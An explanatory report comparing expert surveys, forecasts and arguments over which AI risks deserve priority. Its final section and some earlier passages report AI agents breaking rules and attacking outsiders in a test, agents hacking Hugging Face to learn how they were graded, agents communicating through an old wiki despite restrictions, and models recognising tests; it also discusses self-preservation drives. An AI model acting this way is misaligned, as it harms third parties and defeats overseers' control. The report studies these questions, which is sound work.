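A few raters can also raise the ranking of a whole subject. Five areas about groups of agents are in the top 18, but each received only five to seven ratings on either measure, probably from many of the same people. People who publish on a subject may overrate it too. However, the low scores for deep-learning theory suggest that specialists don't always promote their own fields, or at least don't present them as ways to prevent disasters.

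The ranking covers only 76 of the 105 areas, because O'Brien and colleagues dropped 29 that had fewer than three ratings for importance or tractability. They dropped every area under fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy. One of the dropped areas was work on limiting the concentration of power, a danger that the Delphi panel put in its top five. These areas are missing because of who answered the survey, not because respondents rated them poorly. Policy research is missing because O'Brien and colleagues included only technical work.

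The general preference for testing and monitoring is more believable than the exact order because it appears across many areas, including some with far more ratings. For instance, work on finding abilities that a model has not yet shown came sixth, with 16 ratings on each measure. But the results date from early 2025, before much of the evidence that models recognise tests and that their reasoning is becoming harder to monitor. That evidence could make testing and monitoring research seem more important, less tractable or both.

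### What safety leaders wanted more of

The 2026 Summit on Existential Security was a small meeting for people who lead or strongly influence work on existential risk. Its organisers surveyed attendees in February 2026, and 59 agreed to have their answers published. The median respondent put the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 at 25%.

Organisers asked whether, "on the current margin", people working on existential risks should put more or fewer resources into various problems. Answers ran from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more):

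| Problem | Average answer |
|---|---|
| People using AI to seize power, for example to create a permanent authoritarian state | +0.78 |
| "Better futures", or making the long-run future good as well as avoiding disaster | +0.51 |
| Takeover by misaligned AI | −0.14 |

Of the 59 respondents, 43 wanted more or much more effort on takeovers by people. Respondents leaned slightly against more resources for misaligned AI, which is surprising because concern about this danger was a major reason the field began. That lean came almost entirely from those who did not expect a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence until after 2032. Those who expected it sooner leaned towards more resources.

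The −0.14 is also very close to zero. The organisers did not report how spread out the answers were, but if the standard deviation was about 1, the 95% margin of error would be about ±0.26. The survey therefore doesn't show that safety leaders as a group want less work on misalignment, although they supported additional work on takeovers by people much more strongly.

People can want fewer additional resources for a problem and still think it important. Someone might, for example, consider misalignment the greatest danger but prefer to fund something that almost nobody works on. One respondent wrote that all the problems deserved much more support and that the answers mainly showed which were most neglected. Another wanted less effort on AI-enabled bioterrorism because national security agencies would probably deal with it.

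Respondents could also name up to three fields that should get significantly more resources. The most popular were advocacy, policy and governance, advocacy aimed at companies, and relations between China and the United States. Technical safety research came tenth of fourteen, with 15%. Many attendees had also written memos for the meeting, in which they broadly agreed that a lack of talented people holds the field back more than a lack of money. If so, an extra $10 million might achieve less than the IAPS respondents expected.

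A critic objected that the organisers had mostly invited people with similar views. Prominent members of this circle had also written memos calling for more work on takeovers by people, and the organisers had put these memos on the reading list, so a poll of the attendees could make a few influential opinions look like independent agreement. The critic guessed that the invitees represented about 30% of thinking on existential risk and AI safety. Another reader thought that averaging so many attendees' answers hid the opinions of the few real leaders.

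The organiser who replied agreed that the meeting was selective because it focused on existential risk, and that some people took the survey after reading the memos and the agenda. But attendees soon began voting on which memos to promote. Memos about risks from aligned AI got many votes, while some of the organisers' original choices got fewer. The organiser also thought that many people had formed their opinions earlier, and that many had probably answered before seeing the memos or the full agenda, but did not have complete data on this.

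The reply weakens the claim that the reading list created the result, but it doesn't answer the objection about invitations, because votes by the same attendees can't show what people outside the group would have chosen. Comparing responses submitted before the memos appeared with those submitted after would at least test the effect of the reading.

### Forecasts of major harm

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly questions a panel of AI experts, superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and members of the public. In an earlier round, which LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) describes, the experts were 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 think-tank researchers. The ninth round, in May and June 2026, was about serious harm. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports forecasts for two very different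 kinds of event:

- A **major harm event** is one caused by AI that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage.
- A **global catastrophe** kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years, which today would mean more than 800 million deaths.

The median expert gave a 62% chance of a major harm event by the end of 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. The public's figure was 35%. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, followed by military systems. They less often expected it to come from transport accidents or from people deliberately using AI as a weapon.

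The median expert's answer about a global catastrophe related to AI depended heavily on how fast AI was assumed to advance before 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks.

| AI-related catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
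| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Forecasters estimated that rapid AI progress would make a catastrophe five times as likely by 2050 or 2100, and more than twelve times as likely by 2030. They said faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. Some doubted that any disaster would kill a tenth of humanity, because they expected smaller disasters to lead to safeguards first.

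Turning these figures into an overall probability requires an estimate of how likely each scenario is. A person who thought slow and rapid progress equally likely, and ignored everything in between, would put the risk by 2100 at 6%, while someone sure of rapid progress would put it at 10%. Critics of an earlier round complained that even its slow scenario assumed very capable AI. The designers replied that panellists were choosing the scenario that matched best, so the slow scenario also covered anything slower.

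In the rapid scenario, the median expert attributed about two-thirds of all global catastrophic risk this century to AI, compared with about 30% in the slow scenario. Rapid progress also raised other forecasts. The median expert expected cybercrime losses reported to the FBI to reach $70 billion in 2031 with rapid progress and $46 billion with slow progress. If progress was rapid, experts gave about a 25% chance that two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040.

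The institute used the same definition of catastrophe in a 2022 tournament. Rose Hadshar and the institute reported that experts in that tournament put the risk from AI by 2100 at 12%, while superforecasters put it at about 2%. The experts' figure is close to the new estimate for rapid progress, but the 2022 question didn't specify a pace of progress and the panels differed, so the comparison can't show whether opinion has changed.

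### Comparing the forecasts with the Delphi study

The Delphi panel put the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities by 2030 at 21.5%, while the forecasters' estimate was 1% or less. Most of the gap comes from how the two groups defined catastrophe. The Delphi panel counted a $100 billion loss, whereas the forecasters required more than 800 million deaths.

The institute's "major harm event" is a closer match because it has the same financial threshold. Experts gave a 62% chance of such an event by 2050 and, if one happened, a 25% chance that it would come by 2031. Together, these imply about a 15% chance by 2031. The threshold for deaths is 50 instead of a million, so the event should be more likely, yet the Delphi panel gave a higher probability to catastrophe from a single risk.

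Part of the difference may come from harms that the forecasters weren't asked to count, such as permanent authoritarian rule. The Delphi panel could also count losses that built up over five years, while the forecasters had to predict an event. The participants probably differed too. Saeri and colleagues chose specialists in AI risk and acknowledge that experts in a subject often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do.

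| Exercise | Who was asked | What they compared | Scale | What came top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi study, late 2025 (Saeri and colleagues) | 272 specialists in AI risk | 24 dangers | Severity from 1 to 5, based on probabilities for 2025–2030 | Dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, and weapons and cyberattacks, almost level |
| IAPS survey, early 2025 (O'Brien and colleagues) | 53 technical researchers | 105 research areas, of which 76 had enough ratings | Importance × tractability, from 1 to 25 | Forecasting which abilities appear as models grow |
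| Summit on Existential Security, February 2026 | 59 attendees | Problems that might need more resources | −2 (much less) to +2 (much more) | People using AI to seize power |
| Expert forecasting panel, mid-2026 (Forecasting Research Institute) | AI experts, superforecasters and the public | Probabilities of specific harms, with no overall ranking | 0–100% | Infrastructure errors and cyberattacks, as the most expected causes of a major harm event |

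## Why experts disagree about which problems matter most

Rankings differ partly because the surveys ask different questions, but experts also disagree when they answer the same one. Misalignment, for example, was among the risks that most divided the Delphi panel. Some researchers put loss of control first because they think it could happen within a few years and would be permanent. Others prioritize the harm AI already does, especially to people with little power. Still others expect AI to spread slowly enough for society to handle its dangers as it has handled those of earlier technologies.

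### The case for putting loss of control first

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly backed him, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). The same week, Paul Christiano joined OpenAI's non-profit board and published his own warning. In October Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of UK AISI, called for a pause in AI development.

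In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) says he thinks fully automating AI research could take anywhere from several months to several years. OpenAI has predicted that it might be able to do so within 18 months. Automated researchers could then build better ones, a loop called *recursive self-improvement*. If the loop is strong enough to overcome diminishing returns and shortages of computing power, six months could bring more algorithmic progress than the near-decade since the invention of the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Christiano expects this to produce superintelligence, AI far more capable than people.

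Companies train AI agents to maximize reward. This may lead agents to seek power, undermine human control and hide what they have done. Christiano thinks recent incidents show that the danger is more than theoretical. Rapid improvement in AI would make these problems harder to fix and more harmful if left unfixed.

All three researchers have put numbers on the risk:

| Researcher | Estimate | Outcome | Period |
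|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | 4%, rising to 15% | Catastrophic, irreversible loss of control | One year, then three years |
| Hubinger | Over 10% | AI kills everyone | Ten years |
| Irving | About 50% | Smarter-than-human AI leads to everyone's death | Depends on what people do in the next 2–10 years |

The estimates cover different outcomes and periods, so Irving isn't necessarily the most pessimistic. None of the three is mainly worried about today's models. Hubinger rates the risk from existing models as "low", according to Outlook India's *AI Could 'Kill All Humans'?*. But in a post that Newport quotes in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Hubinger wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

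Cal Newport, a computer scientist and writer, thinks people who worry about superintelligence are worrying about a machine nobody can build. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026), he argues that larger language models won't be nearly enough, that many key innovations are missing, and that futurists have been promoting recursive self-improvement since the 1960s.

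An old idea can still be right, however. Christiano's argument requires only AI that can do the work of the people looking for a route to superintelligence, even if nobody knows that route today. In a sign of movement in that direction, Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude writes more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns Claude AI is building itself faster than expected*. But writing code is only part of research, and Christiano calls the evidence on the strength of the loop "very uncertain".

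Some experts also object to putting numbers on the risk. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) collects estimates of "p(doom)", the informal name for the probability of an AI catastrophe. Some people mean extinction by "doom", while others include the collapse of civilisation. The estimates run as high as 99.99%, from the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, says any figure is a wild guess but that doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. A 2024 essay in AI as Normal Technology, the newsletter of the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that such probabilities are "too unreliable to inform policy" (listed in *At a glance*).

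Christiano and Irving largely accept that their figures are imprecise. Christiano uses his to convey roughly how big the problem is. Irving (2026) says in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* that the 50% reflects how many basic debates are unresolved, and expects them to stay that way until it is too late to change course. This is a reasonable reply, because if nobody can justify an estimate of 50%, the same is true of 0.01%, and a government still has to decide what to do.

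### The case for putting present and unequal harms first

Automated systems already treat some people unfairly, so recognizing this problem doesn't require a forecast. Victor Zhenyi Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, points to hiring algorithms that discriminate against women and racial minorities. These systems often cause harm during normal operation, without an attacker or a malfunction.

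Warnings about extinction treat humanity as a single group, which can hide differences in who gets hurt. Wang therefore asks "safety for whom?" Kamala Harris, then the US vice-president, made a similar point at Britain's 2023 summit. She asked whether it is not existential for a woman when an abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfakes.

The philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson argue in *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023) that the field's mainly technical agenda is inadequate for both current and future dangers. For example, a model that does exactly what its user intends is no protection against a user who intends to rig an election. They say that only a *sociotechnical* approach, which studies a technology together with the people and institutions that use it, can limit either kind of danger.

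Critics also object to the influence that warnings about superintelligence give the people building AI. *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) describes technology leaders who present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can make it safe.

Supporters of work on loss of control can answer that extinction would also kill everyone who now suffers from discrimination. Extinction would be permanent, whereas a government can replace a biased benefits system and compensate its victims. Even a fairly small chance of extinction could therefore deserve more attention than a certain but limited harm.

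This is the best argument against putting present harms first, but it doesn't show that work meant to prevent catastrophe will succeed. Wang observes that fear of catastrophe has added to American anxiety about China winning an AI race, and that the resulting tension could increase existential risk as much as reduce it, so even someone who cares only about extinction would need to study the politics.

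The two sides also disagree about whether talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025). In three experiments with 10,800 people in total, headlines about catastrophe made readers more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. This is good evidence about the public, but it doesn't cover budgets, where the competition is more direct. Lazar and Nelson noted in 2023 that AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harm from existing products, though this doesn't show that the cuts funded the research.

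### The case for treating AI as an ordinary technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI is a normal technology rather than a new species that people must either worship or fear. The paper is the source of the phrase that the UCL team applied to its respondents. Narayanan and Kapoor also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the term doesn't mean that AI is unimportant. They expect AI's effects to depend on how people put it to use, and they expect this to take much longer than inventing it. A hospital that buys a better diagnostic model still has to test it, train its staff and work out who is responsible for mistakes.

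That delay would give society time to adapt, so Narayanan and Kapoor prefer societal resilience to *nonproliferation*, which means limiting powerful AI to a few organisations. Nonproliferation would give those organisations a great deal of power, and one failure could affect everybody. Alignment is also only one way to control a model. Engineers can audit it, monitor it, restrict its access and build in ways to shut it down.

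The AI Futures Project thinks this underestimates the speed of progress. Its reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, predicts that AI will begin to improve itself within 2 to 10 years and soon overcome the limits that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on. In *My AI Opinions*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander gives even odds that AI will take less than four years to go from the range of human ability to superhuman intelligence. He expects society to take longer than that to adopt human-level AI, so superhuman systems would probably arrive while institutions such as hospitals were still installing human-level ones.

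Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that preparation is useless if nobody knows what to prepare for. In a review on Jotwell, a legal scholar takes them to claim that anything people do now about superintelligence will turn out to have been "mistargeted". The scholar adds that the argument applies only to overly aggressive safety laws, not to laws on deepfakes, lost jobs or other harms from current systems and their near successors.

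The reply is stronger against some preparations than others. A law written for one imagined kind of superintelligence could easily fail to fit the systems people actually build, but protecting model weights from theft and preparing hospitals for cyberattacks would help in many futures. Both measures also count as resilience, so the two sides may agree on more policies than their forecasts suggest.

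Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, told a machine-learning conference that the framework is correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement. He thinks people should take that possibility seriously but denies that any laboratory milestone will suddenly put everybody out of work.

Some people who doubt superintelligence also dislike the alternative label, "normal technology". Audrey Watters, a critic of technology in schools, called a talk about AI in education *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (Watters, 2026). People can consider a technology ordinary and still want to keep it out of classrooms.

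### Does knowing the arguments make people worry?

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field investigated whether sceptics reject the arguments about catastrophic risk or have not encountered them. Field emailed 1,090 people, mainly authors from the NeurIPS conference, and 111 (about 10%) answered. Respondents rated their familiarity with eight technical concepts, four of them from AI safety, and their agreement with nine statements. Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

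The table shows six of the statements. The last three columns give average agreement on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Share who agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
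| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Advanced AIs will develop self-preservation drives | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Field found two clusters of opinion among experts. Those who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could switch them off and that warnings were exaggerated. Those who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected it to have a drive to preserve itself and wanted more caution.

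The clusters are less separate than their names suggest. Since 77% of respondents thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% thought the risks were overstated, at least 20% must have agreed with both. Safety researchers and other respondents also gave similar answers about self-preservation drives, but they differed far more about whether people could turn off a badly behaved system. However, every figure in the safety researchers' column is a multiple of one-seventh, so their averages apparently come from only seven people.

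Many respondents knew little about AI safety theory. For example, about 63% had never heard of *instrumental convergence* or had heard only the name, and 21% knew it at least fairly well. Instrumental convergence is the idea that almost any goal gives a capable agent reason to protect itself and gain resources. Respondents who knew more about it were somewhat less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounted for only about 5% of the variation in answers.

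Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. People who are already worried may also seek out the research. Safety researchers make the comparison harder to interpret, because they need to know the concepts for their work and probably chose it because they were already concerned. For example, 15% of those who knew scalable oversight well agreed that "we can always just turn off the AI", compared with 41% of the rest. The first group had only about 25 people, about four of whom agreed. If it included all seven safety researchers and none of them agreed, the figure for the other 18 would be about 22%. With so few people, the remaining gap between 22% and 41% could be due to chance.

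Only the part of the survey that randomly assigned readings could show cause and effect. Respondents read one of four short texts: a warning by Stuart Russell, an essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy, a dramatic near-future scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a magazine article that didn't mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people reached this part, about 22 for each text, and five minutes of reading is very different from years of study. The experiment suggests that a short explanation won't persuade many sceptics, but it can't show that familiarity has no effect.

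Half of the respondents expected advanced AI to develop self-preservation drives, though far fewer knew much about instrumental convergence, the argument that predicts such drives. People can reach the same conclusion from films, common sense or their own research, and those who know the argument well can still think it is wrong.

### Where company and university researchers parted

People in AI companies and people in universities see different evidence and have different reasons to believe it. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) explored this through interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier companies, four had left them, nine were academics, and the others came from non-profits and other companies.

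Twenty of the 25 researchers interviewed named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. In 18 interviews, researchers said it would make other dangers worse, because anything that speeds up all of AI also speeds up work on hacking or biological weapons. In 17, they worried that people and institutions would fall behind. Only two researchers clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself.

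Researchers disagreed much more about how hard it would be to automate research. Those at frontier companies mostly saw a fairly clear path from better coding to automated research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. One doctoral student thought language models could produce ordinary ideas but not the rare ones that change a field, partly because even experts struggle to recognise those in advance.

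Several explanations for the split came up in the interviews. Company researchers had watched models overcome one supposed limit after another, and their managers encouraged them to discuss self-improvement. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism and where people remember decades of broken promises about AI. One said that raising the subject at a university could get a person "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". People who already expect rapid progress are also more likely to join these companies. Sceptics pointed out that companies dependent on investors have reason to exaggerate.

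A person's job can affect their opinions, but people can also choose jobs that fit the opinions they already hold, and interviews can't separate the two effects. They also can't show how common either view is, because only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and Field and colleagues deliberately recruited people who had worked on or thought about the subject. The figure of 20 out of 25 probably overstates concern among AI researchers in general. The explanations are still useful because they come from people on both sides of the split.

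### Where opposing arguments diverge

Interviewees can explain their own reasoning, but they may misunderstand their opponents'. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026; first released in December 2025) compared the arguments directly, using transcripts from the first 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, whose guests include many people in AI. Language models extracted each guest's conclusions about AI's effects and the premises behind them, including some that the guest never stated.

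The models then sorted the premises into five types: claims of fact ("Complex software has always contained bugs"), forecasts ("AI will keep improving"), causal beliefs ("A personal assistant would block persuasive attacks by other AIs"), value judgements, and definitions.

For existential risk, Koçak and colleagues paired 87 optimistic conclusions with 106 pessimistic ones and found that 82% of the pairs conflicted. They then used the models to look for *root* disagreements in each conflicting pair, meaning those that didn't follow from another disagreement. The table compares the root disagreements with the premises the guests used, and also gives results for a similar debate about jobs. The figures for definitions are the remainder after subtracting the other four types.

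| Type | Premises in arguments about existential risk | Root disagreements about existential risk | Root disagreements about jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal beliefs | 29% | 40% | 38% |
| Forecasts | 11% | 26% | 48% |
| Facts | 39% | 19% | 8% |
| Values | 17% | 11% | 7% |
| Definitions | About 5% | About 4% | Under 1% |

People used facts more often than any other type of premise but seldom disagreed about them. About two-thirds of the root disagreements about existential risk concerned causes or forecasts.

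LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, both consider extinction unacceptable, but they disagree about how quickly AI will improve and whether people could recover from a serious failure. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually, so that people can develop defences as they go, much as spam filters developed alongside spam. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual-motion machine, because it would require extremely complex software to run without a single bug for a century or more.

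Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196, so the extraction seems reliable. Classifying the disagreements is harder, because a sentence such as "we would lose control" can contain both a forecast and a causal belief. The sample is also limited to people one podcaster chose to interview.

The more serious limitation is that the study compares optimists and pessimists on the same subject. It doesn't compare someone who puts extinction first with someone who puts discrimination first. Those two people might agree about every probability and still disagree about how much an injustice that is certain to happen matters compared with a possible catastrophe. Values may therefore play a larger part in disputes over priorities than in disputes over whether AI will kill everyone. The study's third debate, about AI and human relationships, hints at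 this, since about a third of the disagreements were over values, but the sample was too small to show that this share was unusually high.

### Five sources of disagreement

The expected speed of AI progress matters because slow progress lets people learn from small accidents before large ones happen. Among attendees at the Summit on Existential Security, expected speed was also linked to views on misaligned AI.

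People who agree about how fast AI will advance can still have different **causal beliefs**. Someone might expect superhuman AI in 2028 but think companies will design it without a drive for self-preservation, or that many competing systems will keep one another in check.

Values affect how people compare harms. One person may count every death equally, while another gives extra weight to people whom society has already wronged. They may also disagree about how much to care about people who haven't been born. These differences can remain even when both have seen the same evidence.

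People who disagree about tractability can draw opposite conclusions from the same fact. Hubinger has admitted that Anthropic has no plan for aligning a superintelligence. One funder could conclude that the problem urgently needs money, and another that nobody would know how to spend it.

**Professional position** affects what people see, whom they talk to and what they gain by speaking. Axios reports that some people saw Hubinger's warning as marketing, because Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public. But many researchers with no commercial interest had said similar things for years. By contrast, Christiano's critics worried that joining OpenAI's board would make him less candid. One critic, who had also been affiliated with OpenAI, wrote that such ties had led safety researchers, including the critic, to behave with low integrity. An incentive is a good reason to check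 someone's argument but doesn't show that the argument is wrong.

### How one probability can reverse a ranking

Suppose Ana and Ben each have $10 million to fund either research on controlling advanced AI or audits of automated decisions. They share the same values and agree that losing control of AI would do 1,000,000 units of harm, while unfair automated decisions are certain to do 10,000. They also agree that the research would reduce the chance of losing control by 1% of its current level, and that the audits would prevent 10% of the unfair decisions. Both put the chance of losing control at 25% if AI rapidly improves itself, and at zero otherwise. They disagree only about how likely rapid self-improvement is.

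| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of rapid self-improvement | 80% | 8% |
| Chance of losing control (25% of the row above) | 20% | 2% |
| Expected harm from losing control | 200,000 | 20,000 |
| Harm that control research would prevent (1%) | 2,000 | 200 |
| Harm that audits would prevent (10% of 10,000) | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Ana funds the control research and Ben funds the audits. The two options are equally good when the chance of rapid self-improvement is 40%, so Ana or Ben would switch if evidence moved their estimate past that point.

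Ben could hold the same ranking for other reasons. He would also reach 200 if he accepted Ana's 80% but thought the research a tenth as effective as she does, or a loss of control a tenth as bad. A survey of top priorities alone therefore couldn't distinguish a disagreement about the future from one about tractability or values.

Large enough stakes can also outweigh a low probability. If Ana and Ben both counted future generations and so treated a loss of control as 100 times worse, the break-even point would fall from 40% to 0.4%, and Ben would agree with Ana. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues similarly that people should allow at least a 1% chance of superintelligence within five years, and that the stakes are high enough for such a chance to justify caution. A critic replying to *The basic argument for AI safety* thinks the starting probability should be much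 lower, since superintelligence is unlikely to arrive in any given decade. Even when the stakes are very large, the result also depends on how much the research would help, and people's guesses about that can differ by more than a factor of 100.

### What the events of 2026 have changed

People disagree less than they did about whether AI agents will break rules and attack outsiders without anyone telling them to. Claude Mythos 5 did so in UK AISI's July test. In another case, hundreds of OpenAI agents gained internet access during an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to find out how they were being graded. Kapoor and Narayanan, two of the best-known sceptics about superintelligence, describe this and other incidents as loss of control in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026). In one of the other incidents, agents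 used an old wiki to communicate despite restrictions.

Experts also disagree less than they did about whether AI can speed up its own development. This was largely a forecast when Field and colleagues held their interviews in 2025. By mid-2026, Anthropic was reporting that AI had begun to speed up AI development, and Narayanan was telling a conference to take recursive self-improvement seriously. It is still unclear whether each improvement will make the next one easier, or whether scarce computing power and harder problems will slow the process.

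Experts agree about what happened in the incidents but disagree about what it means. Kapoor and Narayanan write that the AI safety community has largely treated the incidents as a crisis for alignment. They propose a position between that community's view and that of cybersecurity specialists. If an agent escapes from a badly secured test, one researcher may conclude that the agent had dangerous goals and another that the testers should have secured the test properly. Both can be right, but the first will want more alignment research and the second better security.

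Prior commitments also make it harder to learn from the other side. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) has a section titled "It is hard to understand one worldview when you're committed to another". Field's experiment with readings is consistent with this difficulty.

The incidents have done least to settle the dispute between AI ethics and AI safety. When an agent hacks a website, people have reason to raise their estimate of the risk of losing control of AI, but the incident doesn't help them decide how to weigh that risk against harm that has already happened, such as an algorithm unfairly rejecting a job applicant.
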